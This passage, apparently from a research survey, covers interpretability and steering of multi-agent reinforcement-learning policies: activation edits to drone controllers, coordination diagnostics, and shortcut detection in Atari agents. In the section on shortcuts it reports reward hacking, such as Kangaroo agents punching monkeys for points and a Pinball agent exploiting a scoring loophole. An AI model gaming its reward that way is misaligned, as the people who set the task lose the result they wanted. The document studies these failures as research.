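**Find features.** They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the 30 activations, then looked for features that correlated with measurements of the behaviour they wanted, such as a drone's velocity or the spacing within a group. They split the flights into several sets and scored each feature by its average absolute correlation across the sets, minus the standard deviation of those correlations. For example, a feature with correlations of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 scores 0.5. A feature with correlations of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 has the same average but scores only 0.24, because it is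 less consistent.

**Edit them.** For each selected feature, with strength l, CLAE computes

l′ = m × l + c.

The multiplier m lies between 0.5 and 10, and the offset c between −0.1 and 0.1. The offset is needed because most SAE features are 0 at any moment, and multiplying alone would leave them at 0. The other features keep their values. The SAE's decoder turns the full list back into 30 activations, and the frozen layers compute the rotor commands from them.

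**Learned edits.** A small steering policy, shared by all the drones, chooses m and c for each drone at every step. Das and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with a different reward for each behaviour and a penalty for collisions.

The experiments tested three behaviours with eight simulated drones, using 1,000 arrangements for each behaviour. In the first, every drone had to follow a set velocity profile on its way to the goal. In the second, two groups of four had to fly in squares with half-metre sides. In the third, the drones had to stay out of view of three cameras.

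The table gives the results for the first two. Formation error is the average relative error in the distances between group members, with 0 for a perfect square. The figures in brackets are the share of robots that reached their goals safely.

| Method | Velocity error, m/s | Formation error |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited policy | 0.322 (88.8%) | 0.280 (99.7%) |
| Learned correction to the rotor commands | 0.269 (0.1%) | 0.247 (94.4%) |
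| Fixed edit along one SAE feature | 0.305 (88.2%) | 0.466 (0%) |
| Edit calculated from a linear probe | 0.294 (83.6%) | 0.315 (97.2%) |
| CLAE, multipliers only | 0.318 (86.1%) | 0.276 (98.9%) |
| CLAE, offsets only | 0.129 (85.7%) | 0.096 (81.4%) |
| CLAE | 0.085 (89.9%) | 0.086 (99.4%) |

In the camera task, CLAE reduced sightings from 3,597 to 1,151 per episode, and 91.2% of the robots still arrived safely, down from 92.4%. Offsets alone reduced sightings almost as much, to 1,261, but only 35% of the robots arrived safely. The offsets seem to produce most of the new behaviour, while adding multipliers keeps the flight safe.

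In further tests on formations, passing the activations through the SAE without editing them left the results almost unchanged, so the improvement came from the edits. When the steering policy edited all 30 activations without the SAE, the error rose to 0.797 and only 12.7% of robots arrived safely. CLAE draws m and c from a beta distribution, which is bounded. Training failed with two versions that used a normal distribution instead.

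Das and colleagues tested only the formation task on real drones, moving the whole system from simulation to Crazyflies without further training. In the example flights, the unedited policy split the group around an obstacle, while CLAE kept the drones close together. Das and colleagues report no error or success rate for these flights.

### Does the controller explain the policy?

CLAE gets the frozen policy to avoid cameras, which it didn't do before. This is a reason not to read the edits as an explanation of how the policy normally works. The unedited policy had never encountered cameras, and Das and colleagues note that its activations don't directly represent camera avoidance. They had to choose features using substitutes such as sideways motion and speed.

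The steering policy also receives information that the frozen policy lacks: the target velocities, the distances to the camera zones and, in the formation task, observations of all three other members of the agent's group. It learns how to use this information from a new reward, so it is a second controller that acts through the frozen policy.

The fixed edits support this reading. Adding a constant amount of the feature most associated with a behaviour barely improved velocity tracking and made formations worse than no edit. If the feature had controlled formation flying, increasing it should have helped. The comparison with CLAE is imperfect because the fixed edit used one feature, while CLAE used several, with edits trained for the task.

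The action-correction controller, which changed the rotor commands directly, did much worse than CLAE despite having the same observations, reward and amount of training. This suggests that the frozen layers after the edit turn small changes in activations into commands that keep a drone stable and away from obstacles. The evidence is limited, because part of the gap may come from how each controller was set up. For instance, the velocity reward had no term for reaching the goal, and the action-correction controller missed nearly all of its goals in that task.

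Das and colleagues didn't run CLAE with randomly chosen SAE features, which would be a useful control. If random features worked as well as the selected ones, we would learn little about the policy from the correlations. A more direct test would be to remove the selected features from the unedited policy and check whether the drones' normal speed or spacing changed.

LAE is somewhat closer to an explanation because its edits resemble activations that the policy produces before real collisions. The results are consistent with these activations triggering avoidance. But nobody traced how the edited activations changed the rotor commands, or showed that the policy uses the same mechanism when it avoids a collision without edits.

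An edit to the corridor policy can produce the right action without changing the activation that normally causes it. Lowering h1 by 2 in the free corridor reduces the score to 0, so the robot waits. But patching showed that robot A normally waits because of h2. Discussing PGS, Poupart and colleagues likewise warn that a change in behaviour doesn't by itself establish what a vector means inside the network.

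### Activation edits and weight edits

A weight edit changes the stored network, while an activation edit changes values as the network runs. The two can have the same effect. Adding the same vector at every step is equivalent to changing a bias (the constant that a layer adds to its inputs), which is how Mini and colleagues describe their cheese vector. In robot A's network, adding α times the contrast vector is the same as subtracting 7α from the final score.

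Keeping the edit separate lets an operator strengthen, weaken or remove it. Even in a team with shared weights, the operator can edit one agent's activations and leave the others alone.

Editing weights can change a policy in ways that adding a constant vector to its hidden units can't. Suppose we want robot A to ignore the lamp but still wait for teammates. Changing h2 = ReLU(t + 2c) to ReLU(t) does this. A constant vector shifts every score by the same amount. The robot needs a shift of more than 2 to enter an empty corridor with the lamp on, but any shift above 1 would also send it into an occupied corridor with the lamp off. An activation edit could work if it changed with the lamp. CLAE's edits do change with the situation, so nobody can fold CLAE into the frozen weights as a new bias.

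Neither editing activations nor changing weights is always better. When Das and colleagues trained the drone policy's weights further for formation flying, the error fell to 0.199, compared with 0.086 for CLAE, and the share of robots arriving safely dropped to 89%. In the two-route grid, further training worked slightly better than PGS. In football, further training failed, but a policy tuned with LoRA, which also changes the weights, completed about as many passes as one steered with PGS.

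### Making a whole team more cooperative

In 2025, Poupart and colleagues proposed steering a whole swarm towards cooperation. No published study appears to have tested this, at least on policies trained together. Experiments on passing and formation flying come closest, but the researchers rewarded those behaviours specifically and didn't look for a general tendency to cooperate or test one in other tasks.

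There is more work on language models. According to *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), adding an "altruism vector" to a model's activations made it give away more money in three bargaining and sharing games, while subtracting the vector had weaker and less consistent effects. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) builds similar vectors from pairs of prompts, one telling the model it has a personality trait completely and the other telling it that it does not have the trait at all. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) investigates whether vectors can keep the members of a language-model team to their assigned roles. These models learned about altruism and roles from human text, so a drone policy may have no comparable directions. Even in language models, some vectors have produced the opposite of the intended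 behaviour, according to earlier work cited in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025).

Adding the same steering vector to every agent may also be the wrong way to coordinate a team. In the corridor game, two unsteered copies of robot A's policy both enter and earn −1. If we add the waiting vector to both, they both wait and earn 0. The team earns 1 only if we steer just one robot, so that it waits while the other enters.

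In football, Poupart and colleagues compared one steering vector shared by all players with one per role and one per player. The team completed 2.2 passes per match unsteered, 17.2 with the shared vector, 26.0 with the role vectors and 14.8 with the individual ones. Role vectors look promising, but the standard deviations ranged from 7 to 13 passes, so the order of the three could easily change with more matches.

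## Testing for emergent coordination in recorded behaviour

The role vectors made a football team pass more often, but a pass count doesn't show whether the players were responding to each other. Coordination here means that one agent's behaviour depends on what the others do. Researchers look for this dependence in rollouts, and often don't need access to the networks' internals.

### High reward without coordination

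A team can earn a high reward even when no agent responds to another. The agents may work separately, like the two robots that deliver packages in different rooms, or they may have fixed behaviours that happen to fit together, as with the MADDPG agent that nearly always covered the same landmark.

*Who is Helping Whom* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) measures how often the cooks in Overcooked use each other's work. It translates recorded games into symbolic actions, each with the conditions it requires and the effects it produces. Two actions are interdependent if one cook's action creates a condition that the other cook's later action needs, as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. The interdependence is constructive if the onion ends up in a soup and the cooks don't just pass it back and forth.

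One study tested agents from four training methods meant to produce agents that cooperate well with unfamiliar partners. On a layout where either cook can make soup alone, a pair of identical COLE agents and a pair of identical HSP agents each scored 120, but the COLE pair averaged 10.23 constructive interdependencies and the HSP pair 1.82.

The researchers paired each agent with a human in a study with 31 people, after a pilot with five others. Reward and constructive interdependence correlated weakly on the same layout (r = 0.19) and strongly on one where the cooks must pass items across a counter (r = 0.81). The second layout itself partly produces the strong correlation, because nobody can finish a soup there without a hand-over.

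On the open layout, the agents ignored 70% to 98% of the hand-overs that people started, compared with 37% to 41% on the forced one. But the method counts any onion left on the counter as an offer, though some people may just have wanted to put it down. It also misses coordination that involves no object, such as stepping aside.

A higher count doesn't necessarily make a team better either. When Biswas and colleagues added a bonus for constructive interdependence to the training reward, the agents relied on each other more, but their task reward stayed about the same.

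### Mutual information between actions

A more general approach is to ask how much one agent's action reveals about another's. For two quantities X and Y, the mutual information is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

the formula that Lowe and colleagues applied to messages and responses. It is 0 if X and Y are independent. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is bits.

Suppose robots A and B meet many times in the corridor game. The team earns 1 if exactly one robot enters, 0 if both wait and −1 if both enter. The table gives the share of meetings with each outcome for four possible pairs of robots.

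| Pair | Both enter | Only A enters | Only B enters | Both wait | Mutual information, bits | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choices | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Usually opposite actions | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.7 |
| Usually the same action | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.28 | −0.2 |
| A always enters, B always waits | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the pair that usually takes opposite actions, each robot enters half the time, so if they chose independently, each of the four outcomes would have a share of 0.25. The two common outcomes contribute 2 × 0.4 × log(0.4/0.25) = 0.54 bits and the two rare ones contribute 2 × 0.1 × log(0.1/0.25) = −0.26 bits, for a total of 0.28 bits.

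The pair whose agents usually choose the same action as each other has the same mutual information, although this dependence lowers the team's reward. The pair with the highest reward has a mutual information of 0 because its actions never vary. Mutual information therefore detects dependence whether or not it helps the team, and can't detect coordination between agents whose actions never vary.

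Two agents may also act alike because they see the same thing. If a traffic light is green half the time and two robots both enter on green and wait on red, their actions share 1 bit of mutual information, though neither robot responds to the other. Conditional mutual information corrects for this. It is the average of the mutual information within each combination of observations, weighted by how often that combination occurs. Given the light's colour, the robots' actions share 0 bits.

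Decentralised agents sample their actions independently, so two reactive robots always score 0 on this conditional measure. They need memory to score above 0. For example, they could take turns by remembering who went first last time.

### An audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera and colleagues used measures of this kind to check whether popular MARL benchmarks lead agents to use memory and coordinate. They trained teams with IPPO and MAPPO, using both feed-forward and recurrent policies for each algorithm. They trained each combination ten times, and agents did not share parameters. They left out MAPPO on the original Overcooked because its agents see the full state, which makes a centralised critic redundant.

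Below, O is an agent's current observation, A its action, H its own history and τ its record of observations and actions up to the previous step. The six diagnostics are:

- memory–reactive gap: the return of recurrent policies minus the return of matched feed-forward policies
- history–action relevance (HAR): I(H_i; A_i | O_i), what an agent's history adds to its current observation as a predictor of its action
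- observation–action relevance (OAR): I(O_i; A_i), how well the current observation alone predicts the action
- private information flow (PIF): I(τ_i, O_i; A_j | τ_j, O_j), what agent i's history and observation add to agent j's own as predictors of j's action
- action–action coupling (AA): I(A_i; A_j | O_i, O_j), the dependence between simultaneous actions
- directed action information (DAI): I(τ_i; A_j | τ_j) averaged over the episode, what agent i's past adds to j's own past as a predictor of j's action

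The researchers divided each information measure by the uncertainty it could have removed, so that the result lies between 0 and 1. To estimate what chance alone would produce, they shuffled each agent's actions within every episode and recalculated the measure.

They concluded that agents benefited from memory if the memory–reactive gap was significant across paired runs (p < 0.05, one-sided Wilcoxon test) and the recurrent policies' HAR exceeded the shuffled average. They concluded that teammate information helped predict actions if PIF exceeded its shuffled average. They inferred synchronous coordination if AA exceeded its shuffled average, and temporal coordination if DAI exceeded its own. OAR had no rule of its own. For each scenario, they used the highest value for any agent under any training combination.

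| Benchmark | Scenarios | Benefit from memory | Teammate information | Synchronous coordination | Temporal coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE, simple moving agents | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX V1, StarCraft-style battles | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX V2, more varied battles | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax, robot bodies with several controllers | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi, a cooperative card game | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
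| Overcooked V1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2, with hidden information | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

HAR exceeded its shuffled average in all 37 scenarios, but memory improved returns in only 16. In the other 21, a policy without memory did about as well or better. MPE, which has only three scenarios, was the only suite that met all four criteria in every scenario.

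The results in those three scenarios depended heavily on the task. In Speaker–Listener, a stationary speaker knows the goal and must guide a listener using a narrow message channel. With recurrent MAPPO, this task had the highest DAI, above 0.15. In Simple Spread, agents have to cover different landmarks without messages, and HAR and PIF were highest. In Simple Reference, each agent sees the other's goal at every step, and HAR was only about 0.06.

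Tessera and colleagues stress that the diagnostics describe the policies these algorithms learned, not what the environments require. A better algorithm might learn to use memory where theirs didn't. In Hanabi, a standard test of acting on hidden information, the recurrent policies had no significant advantage over the feed-forward ones. On one Overcooked V1 layout they scored 220 lower, which suggests that recurrent networks were sometimes just harder to train.

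### How far to trust the information measures

The memory–reactive gap is the most reliable of the six because it compares actual returns. The information measures depend on estimates from limited data, and for some of them the estimates differ from the known correct value.

A feed-forward policy chooses its action from the current observation alone, so its true HAR is exactly 0. But on the SMAX map 3s5z, the estimate was 0.07 for feed-forward IPPO, higher than the 0.05 for recurrent MAPPO. The estimators compare similar data points, and with long observations they can't hold the current observation exactly fixed. Information that the current observation already contains can then seem to come from past ones.

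A more serious problem is that the true PIF is 0 for every team in the audit. Under a decentralised policy, agent j's own history and observation fix its action probabilities, so nothing about agent i can improve the prediction of j's action. The positive results must therefore come from estimation error. Tessera and colleagues treat the rise in measured PIF from one Overcooked V1 layout to nine V2 layouts as validation, because V2's designers deliberately added hidden information. The estimates may well respond to that change, but they can't be measuring PIF as defined.

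Shuffling doesn't solve this, because it also breaks the link between each action and the observation behind it, so the shuffled data have no strong link that could leak into the estimate. A value can also exceed an average by chance about half the time, and the researchers kept the highest value from up to four training combinations. A verdict of "present" is therefore weak evidence, although a verdict of "absent" is cautious.

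DAI is better justified because it leaves out agent j's current observation, so agent i's past can matter through its effect on what j sees next. But a positive result doesn't prove influence. If robot B passes a warning lamp one step before robot A does, B's past predicts A's action even if A ignores B. The paper describes a positive result under its temporal coordination rule as "genuine causal influence", but later says that its measures show statistical dependence, not causation.

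The researchers also tested one prediction by adding noise to the observations of feed-forward IPPO teams. Returns fell more in Simple Spread, where OAR was higher, than in Simple Reference. One would expect this if agents in Simple Spread relied more on their observations, but the test covered only two tasks.

### Grouping whole episodes

Another approach is to look for recurring patterns in complete episodes. *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) introduced MOHBA, which groups the behaviour of teams and of individual agents using only recorded states and actions, not rewards, policies or activations.

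MOHBA compresses each trajectory into one code for the team, z, and one for each agent, z_i. A network then tries to reproduce each agent's actions from the states and that agent's code. Training maximises

Σ log π_i(a_i | s, z_i) − β [Σ_i KL(z_i from the trajectory, z_i predicted from z) + KL(z from the trajectory, prior for z)],

where KL measures the difference between two probability distributions and the prior is a mixture of simple distributions. The first part favours codes that preserve the agents' behaviour. The rest ties each agent's code to the team's and encourages the team codes to form clusters.

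In a test task, three agents each earned reward for reaching any of three hills. Omidshafiei and colleagues recorded 25,000 trajectories from 50 training runs. Two runs ended with similar returns but different behaviour. The codes showed that only one of the three agents had behaved the same way in both.

MOHBA also found team clusters in this task, such as two agents on one hill and the third on another. But an agent is rewarded for reaching a hill whatever the others do, so a team cluster isn't evidence of coordination. It may only reflect separate habits that the agents learned in the same training run.

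A two-agent game provides better evidence. The agents earn reward if both go to region A or if one goes to A and the other to B, but nothing if both go to B. MOHBA found three clusters, one for each rewarded combination, and none for both agents in B. The agents had therefore learned compatible choices during training. After training, though, each may go to its usual region without observing the other.

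MOHBA has also worked on agents that other people trained. The researchers mixed 400 trajectories from four stages of OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents. People had labelled these stages as chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence. The clusters corresponded well to these labels, although MOHBA was not given them. The researchers compared the clusters and labels only visually and did not score the match.

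### How prey learned to herd

Grouping episodes shows that a behaviour exists, but not how individual decisions produce it. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* explains how they do so for the herding prey whose steering depended mainly on the nearest predator. Prey lost 1 point when a predator touched them and received a small penalty for moving. Each observed up to six nearby predators and six nearby prey.

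The explanation uses the predators' Voronoi diagram, which divides the arena into regions according to which predator is nearest. A prey turns away from its nearest predator, then turns back when it crosses into a region where a different predator is nearest. Prey therefore collect along the boundaries between regions. Because they all respond to the same predators, they collect along the same boundaries and form a herd as a by-product of their individual escapes.

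The researchers' maps of how a virtual prey would steer support the first part of this account. The steering output changed with position at a rate of about 40 near the boundaries and less than 5 elsewhere. Prey still formed compact groups when the researchers fixed the policy's acceleration output at its maximum, so the policy did not need to vary acceleration for groups to form.

They also intervened in the environment by holding the predators still for 100 time steps, letting them hunt for 50 and stopping them again. The prey stayed about 0.05 units from the boundary, fell behind when the boundary moved, and returned once the predators had stopped. This happened at four ratios of predator to prey speed, but the deviations were larger when predators were twice as fast.

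Prey controlled by three older, hand-written swarm models also ended up close to the boundary, about 0.10 units away. Being near the boundary is therefore weaker evidence than following it when it moves.

In an open arena without predators, the prey still aligned their directions, though they didn't draw closer together. The account doesn't explain this alignment, which must have another cause because there is no boundary between predators in that case.

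In a walled arena, the researchers tried to isolate the effect of the walls by setting the nearest predator's relative position to (0, 0) for every prey. The prey swirled without hitting the walls. The researchers describe the (0, 0) input as a predator at the prey's position, but the observation also contains zeros when no predator is in range. The test may therefore show how prey move when they detect no predator.

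The other task in the study, in which robots fill a target shape, supports a narrower conclusion. The researchers mapped the critic instead of the policy, and found high values in the empty centre of the shape that moved towards the edge as the centre filled. The pattern appeared for a star and for the letter B, even with noise in the observations. But the reward already required robots to be inside the shape, avoid collisions and explore empty space, so the critic may only have learned what the reward specified.

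### Summaries and answers for people

A rescue operator who supervises several robots may only want to know which robot will do what, and in what order. Boggess and colleagues summarise this in diagrams built from recorded task orders. Each task is a point, labelled with the agents that completed it. Their program draws an arrow from each task to the one the same agent did next, then removes arrows that other paths make redundant.

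Suppose agent 1 completes task A and then C, and agent 2 completes B and then helps with C. The diagram has arrows from A to C and from B to C, but none between A and B, because the recordings don't establish which came first. C is labelled with both agents to mark it as a joint task.

The program answers three types of question from many such diagrams:

- "When do agents 2 and 4 do task C?" It compares situations in which they completed C with those in which they didn't, and finds the shortest logical rule that separates them.
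- "Why don't they do C when only A is complete?" It compares the user's situation with successful cases and reports what is missing.
- "What do the agents do after C?" It lists the tasks that directly follow C, and adds those with an unknown order as tasks that "may" follow.

Boggess and colleagues tested the method on four simulated domains with up to nine agents and 19 tasks. In the largest search-and-rescue setting, the average diagram had 8 points, compared with 534 for a baseline that draws a separate graph for each agent, but each diagram covers one episode and the baseline covers all 100. The 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams, so no single one was typical. In a warehouse with 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones, so it would be of little use to an operator.

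Two user studies compared the method with single-agent methods adapted to teams. Participants used both methods, in an order that varied from person to person, and answered six questions with each.

| | Summaries | Answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 21 |
| Task | Identify who does what, how likely it is and in what order | Predict behaviour after "when", "why not" and "what" answers |
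| Correct answers | 4.25 of 6, against 3.1 for the baseline | Significantly more than the baseline for all three question types |
| Ratings | Higher on one of seven scales, completeness | Higher on all seven scales |

These two studies are among the few that directly test whether an explanation helps people predict what a trained team will do. The effects in the second study were large, with standardised differences between 2.2 and 3.0. But its baseline merged separate explanations for each agent and left out uncertain conditions, so it lacked information that some predictions needed. Neither study included a group that only watched recordings, and the participants were mostly young adults from university mailing lists, not people who operate robots.

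The answers only summarise rollouts, so "Task A must be completed" means only that A came before C in the recorded episodes. The agents may check whether A is done, or A may just lie on the way to C. If someone moved A to the other side of the map, the agents might do C first, and the explanation would be wrong even though the policies hadn't changed.

### What rollouts and activations can each establish

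Rollouts can show facts that depend on both the team and its environment, such as how often two robots jam in a corridor. Neither robot's activations contain these facts.

An investigator who controls the simulator can also use rollouts to test a habit. Suppose robot B normally enters first and robot A waits. The investigator can replace B with a robot that hesitates. If A enters, it was responding to its partner, and if both stand still, A was probably following a fixed rule. This test also works when the original pair's actions never vary, so their mutual information is 0.

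Recordings alone can't distinguish causes that always occur together, such as the teammate and the lamp in robot A's training, but examining the policy's weights and activations can.

Activations can also contain information that hasn't yet affected behaviour, such as an estimate of a partner's speed in a recurrent agent's memory. To find out whether the team relies on that information, the investigator has to change it and let the agents continue, as Grupen did when he overwrote his agents' concepts about their teammates. The effect on coordination appears only in the new rollouts.

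## Finding shortcuts and other biases in learned policies

Suppose the warning lamp in the corridor is stuck on when nobody is inside. Robot A then observes g = 1, t = 0 and c = 1. Its hidden units are (2, 2, 0) and its score is −2, so it waits for as long as the lamp stays on, even though the corridor is empty. No test that used only situations from training could have revealed this, because in all of them the lamp was on exactly when the teammate was in the corridor.

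The lamp is a shortcut, a cue that a policy relies on because it was correlated with reward in training, even though the task is about something else. Researchers also call this reliance the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

### Shortcuts and other causes of odd behaviour

Several other causes can produce behaviour that looks just as strange in a recording. They call for different remedies.

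| Cause | Example in the corridor | What would change the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Robot A waits for the lamp with nobody inside | Training in which the lamp and the teammate sometimes disagree |
| Poor reward | A drives in and out because every entry earns a point | A different reward |
| Too little training | A hesitates in situations it has rarely met | More of the same training |
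| Convention | A always lets the robot from the north go first | Training with partners that follow other rules |

More of the same training would not remove the shortcut, because the lamp would still match the teammate. The convention is harmless as long as every partner follows it.

In the Atari game Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) report in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that trained agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch. The agents do this because of the poor reward, not because of a misleading cue.

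### Sorting relevance maps into clusters

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives one map per decision, and a person who reads the maps one by one may never reach the revealing ones. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced a semi-automated search called Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It works in four steps:

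1. Compute LRP maps for many decisions of one kind, such as all the pictures of horses in a dataset.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group them by spectral clustering, which uses the similarity between every pair of maps.
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to judge how many groups there are, and show the groups to a person.

One common form of spectral clustering puts the similarities in a table A and computes the eigenvalues of

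L = D − A,

where D is a diagonal table with each map's total similarity to the others. Groups with no similarity between them would each produce an eigenvalue of 0. Suppose there are five maps, three of one type and two of another, with a similarity of 1 within each type and 0.1 between types. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.5, 2.3, 3.2 and 3.2. The largest jump comes after the second, which suggests two clusters.

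The person then looks for a cluster that makes no sense for the task and tests the suspected cue by changing it. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with an older type of image classifier. SpRAy found four clusters among the horse pictures. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and similar surroundings. In the other two, it lay on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" decision. Pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

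The researchers had already noticed the tag in individual maps, but they had missed a second shortcut when they inspected the maps by hand. A neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that fills out pictures to a square. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also clustered maps from single agents playing Atari Pinball and Breakout, but their most striking result on games came from individual maps. The Pinball agent's maps assigned no relevance to the flippers, and recordings showed that the agent nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch forever. The agent was exploiting a loophole in the game's rules, so this counts as a case of poor rewards.

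The search works best when a shortcut affects only some decisions. Robot A's lamp has a relevance of −4 in every training situation with a teammate inside, so it would not produce an unusual cluster. An investigator would have to ask why the most common pattern gives the lamp more relevance than the teammate. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy on image classifiers as a way to label pictures that contain a misleading cue. They report that it performed poorly when the features were complex or when very few pictures broke the usual pattern.

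In 2025, Poupart and colleagues proposed the same combination of LRP and spectral clustering for MARL policies and suggested comparing what different agents perceive. For example, if LRP assigns the lamp high relevance for only one robot in a fleet, that robot may have learned a shortcut that the others lack. No published study appears to have tried this since. The closest later work, *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), finds clusters of behaviour in single agents and matches individual actions to them.

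### Pong agents that follow the opponent

The clearest example of a shortcut that relies on another player comes from Pong. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay. When Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle correlated at 0.996. An agent can therefore play well by lining up its own paddle with the opponent's. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable cue.

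They discovered this with a readable model rather than a direct method. Their agents, called SCoBots, compute relations between named objects, such as the vertical distance between two paddles, and use these relations to choose actions. After training, VIPER converts the part that chooses the action into a decision tree. In Pong, the tree's path to an action depended on the distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball.

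The researchers then checked ordinary networks that play from pixels. When they hid the opponent's paddle but let the opponent keep playing, both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play. Importance maps of the ordinary networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the networks seemed to be playing sensibly. The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important, but they couldn't show that the network was using it to locate the ball.

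Hiding the opponent's paddle in Pong makes the picture unfamiliar, and that alone could make the agent play worse. A better test keeps the opponent visible but holds it still from the moment it returns the ball until the agent hits the ball back. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran this test on agents from six training algorithms, with 30 games per setting. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

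| Algorithm | Original Pong | Opponent holds still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six agents performed far worse. IMPALA's performance barely changed, though it was one of the weaker players of the original game. Blüml and colleagues suggest several reasons, including how it collects data and updates its policy, but didn't test them separately.

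The altered game isn't too hard to learn. In an earlier experiment in *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) found that the scores of PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong fell from 16.0 to −12.6 when the opponent held still, while PPO agents trained on the altered game scored 18.1. A few human players did poorly on both versions, scoring −13.7 and −12.2.

Together, the tree, the hidden paddle and the motionless opponent are strong evidence that most of these agents depend on the opponent's movements, but the scores don't show exactly how. To confirm that an agent follows the opponent's paddle, an investigator could move that paddle independently of the ball and record where the agent's own paddle goes.

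Blüml and colleagues go further and conclude that deep reinforcement-learning agents consistently rely on shortcuts. They tested simplified or slightly altered versions of 15 games. People improved on 13 of them, while the agents' scores fell sharply on most. But scores can also fall for other reasons. In Kangaroo without monkeys or falling coconuts, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0. An agent that earned its points by punching monkeys would score 0 there even if it hadn't learned a shortcut. *HackAtari* also found that PPO agents still scored 0 after training on this version, so changing the training situations was not enough here, unlike in Pong.

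### Biases that need more than one agent

The Pong opponent is a fixed program, so only one side learns. In a team that trains together, each member can learn cues from its teammates' habits.

There is good evidence that agents come to depend on familiar partners. Matiisen and colleagues' agent 1 failed with scripted teammates, and Grupen's cooks coordinated mainly through the direction their teammate was facing. This dependence is a harmful bias in a robot that must work with new models or with people, but not in a team that never changes.

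Agents may also depend on the order of the other agents in their input, or on the ID number that some shared networks receive. The evidence for this is weaker. Shuffling the agents' order during training kept Matiisen and colleagues' agents from settling on fixed landmarks, but this result doesn't show which part of the input a frozen policy relies on.

An investigator can test a frozen policy by swapping two teammates' places in the input. Suppose another robot has two inputs, t1 and t2, for two teammates of the same type, and a score of

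y = 2g − 3t1 − t2.

When its goal is ahead, the robot waits if teammate 1 is in the corridor (y = −1) but enters if teammate 2 is there (y = 1). Swapping the two teammates' entries changes the action, even though the teammates are identical and one of them is in the corridor in both cases. Tests on recorded behaviour could miss this bias if teammate 2 rarely used the corridor.

This robot treats its teammates unequally, which could cause a collision. No published study appears to have tested frozen MARL policies for this kind of bias by exchanging otherwise identical teammates. One apple picker in Heuillet and colleagues' experiment had a low Shapley value because its own behaviour contributed little, so that result isn't evidence of this bias. Unequal treatment also isn't always a fault. Two identical robots that meet in a corridor need some way to decide who goes first, and an arbitrary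 ID number can settle it.

### Confirming a suspected bias

Researchers have often made interpretability claims without verifying them experimentally. Beylier and colleagues cite a finding by Atrey and colleagues that experiments had verified only 7% of such claims.

To confirm that the lamp is a shortcut, an investigator would switch it on in an empty corridor and change nothing else. A control change of similar size, such as repainting a wall, would show whether the policy reacts to any unfamiliar change. Beylier and colleagues used such a control in Breakout. In their custom Pong, they also swapped the colours of the two balls, and the agents kept their preferences, so colour alone did not explain which ball they chose.

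Other agents in the team may also react to the cue. If the lamp comes on in the simulator, robot B might stop, and robot A might then wait because of B. The investigator should first change the lamp only in A's observation, to isolate A's response to it. Changing it in every agent's observation then shows what would happen if a real lamp got stuck.

It also helps to show that the altered task can be done, as *HackAtari* did by training new agents on it. Otherwise, a low score may only mean that the change removed information any good policy would need.

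### Repairing a bias without causing another

The most direct fix is to train agents in situations where the cue no longer indicates the right action. Agents trained against the motionless Pong opponent no longer failed against it, but *HackAtari* does not report how they played the original game, so they may have replaced one shortcut with another.

A developer can instead remove the cue from the input. Delfosse and colleagues retrained SCoBots without any information about the opponent. The new agents scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for agents that had this information, and they could also play when the opponent was hidden. This worked because the agent can win by returning the ball steeply, which doesn't require seeing the opponent. It wouldn't work for a robot that shares a corridor with teammates, because the robot needs information about them.

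Removing information can lower an agent's score. In Boxing, the same researchers pruned inputs they considered unimportant, including the fighters' past positions. Their table gives a score of 69.0 with pruning and 97.1 without. But their text counts Boxing, where ordinary networks scored 90.3, among the games where SCoBots did better, so either the table or the text may contain an error.

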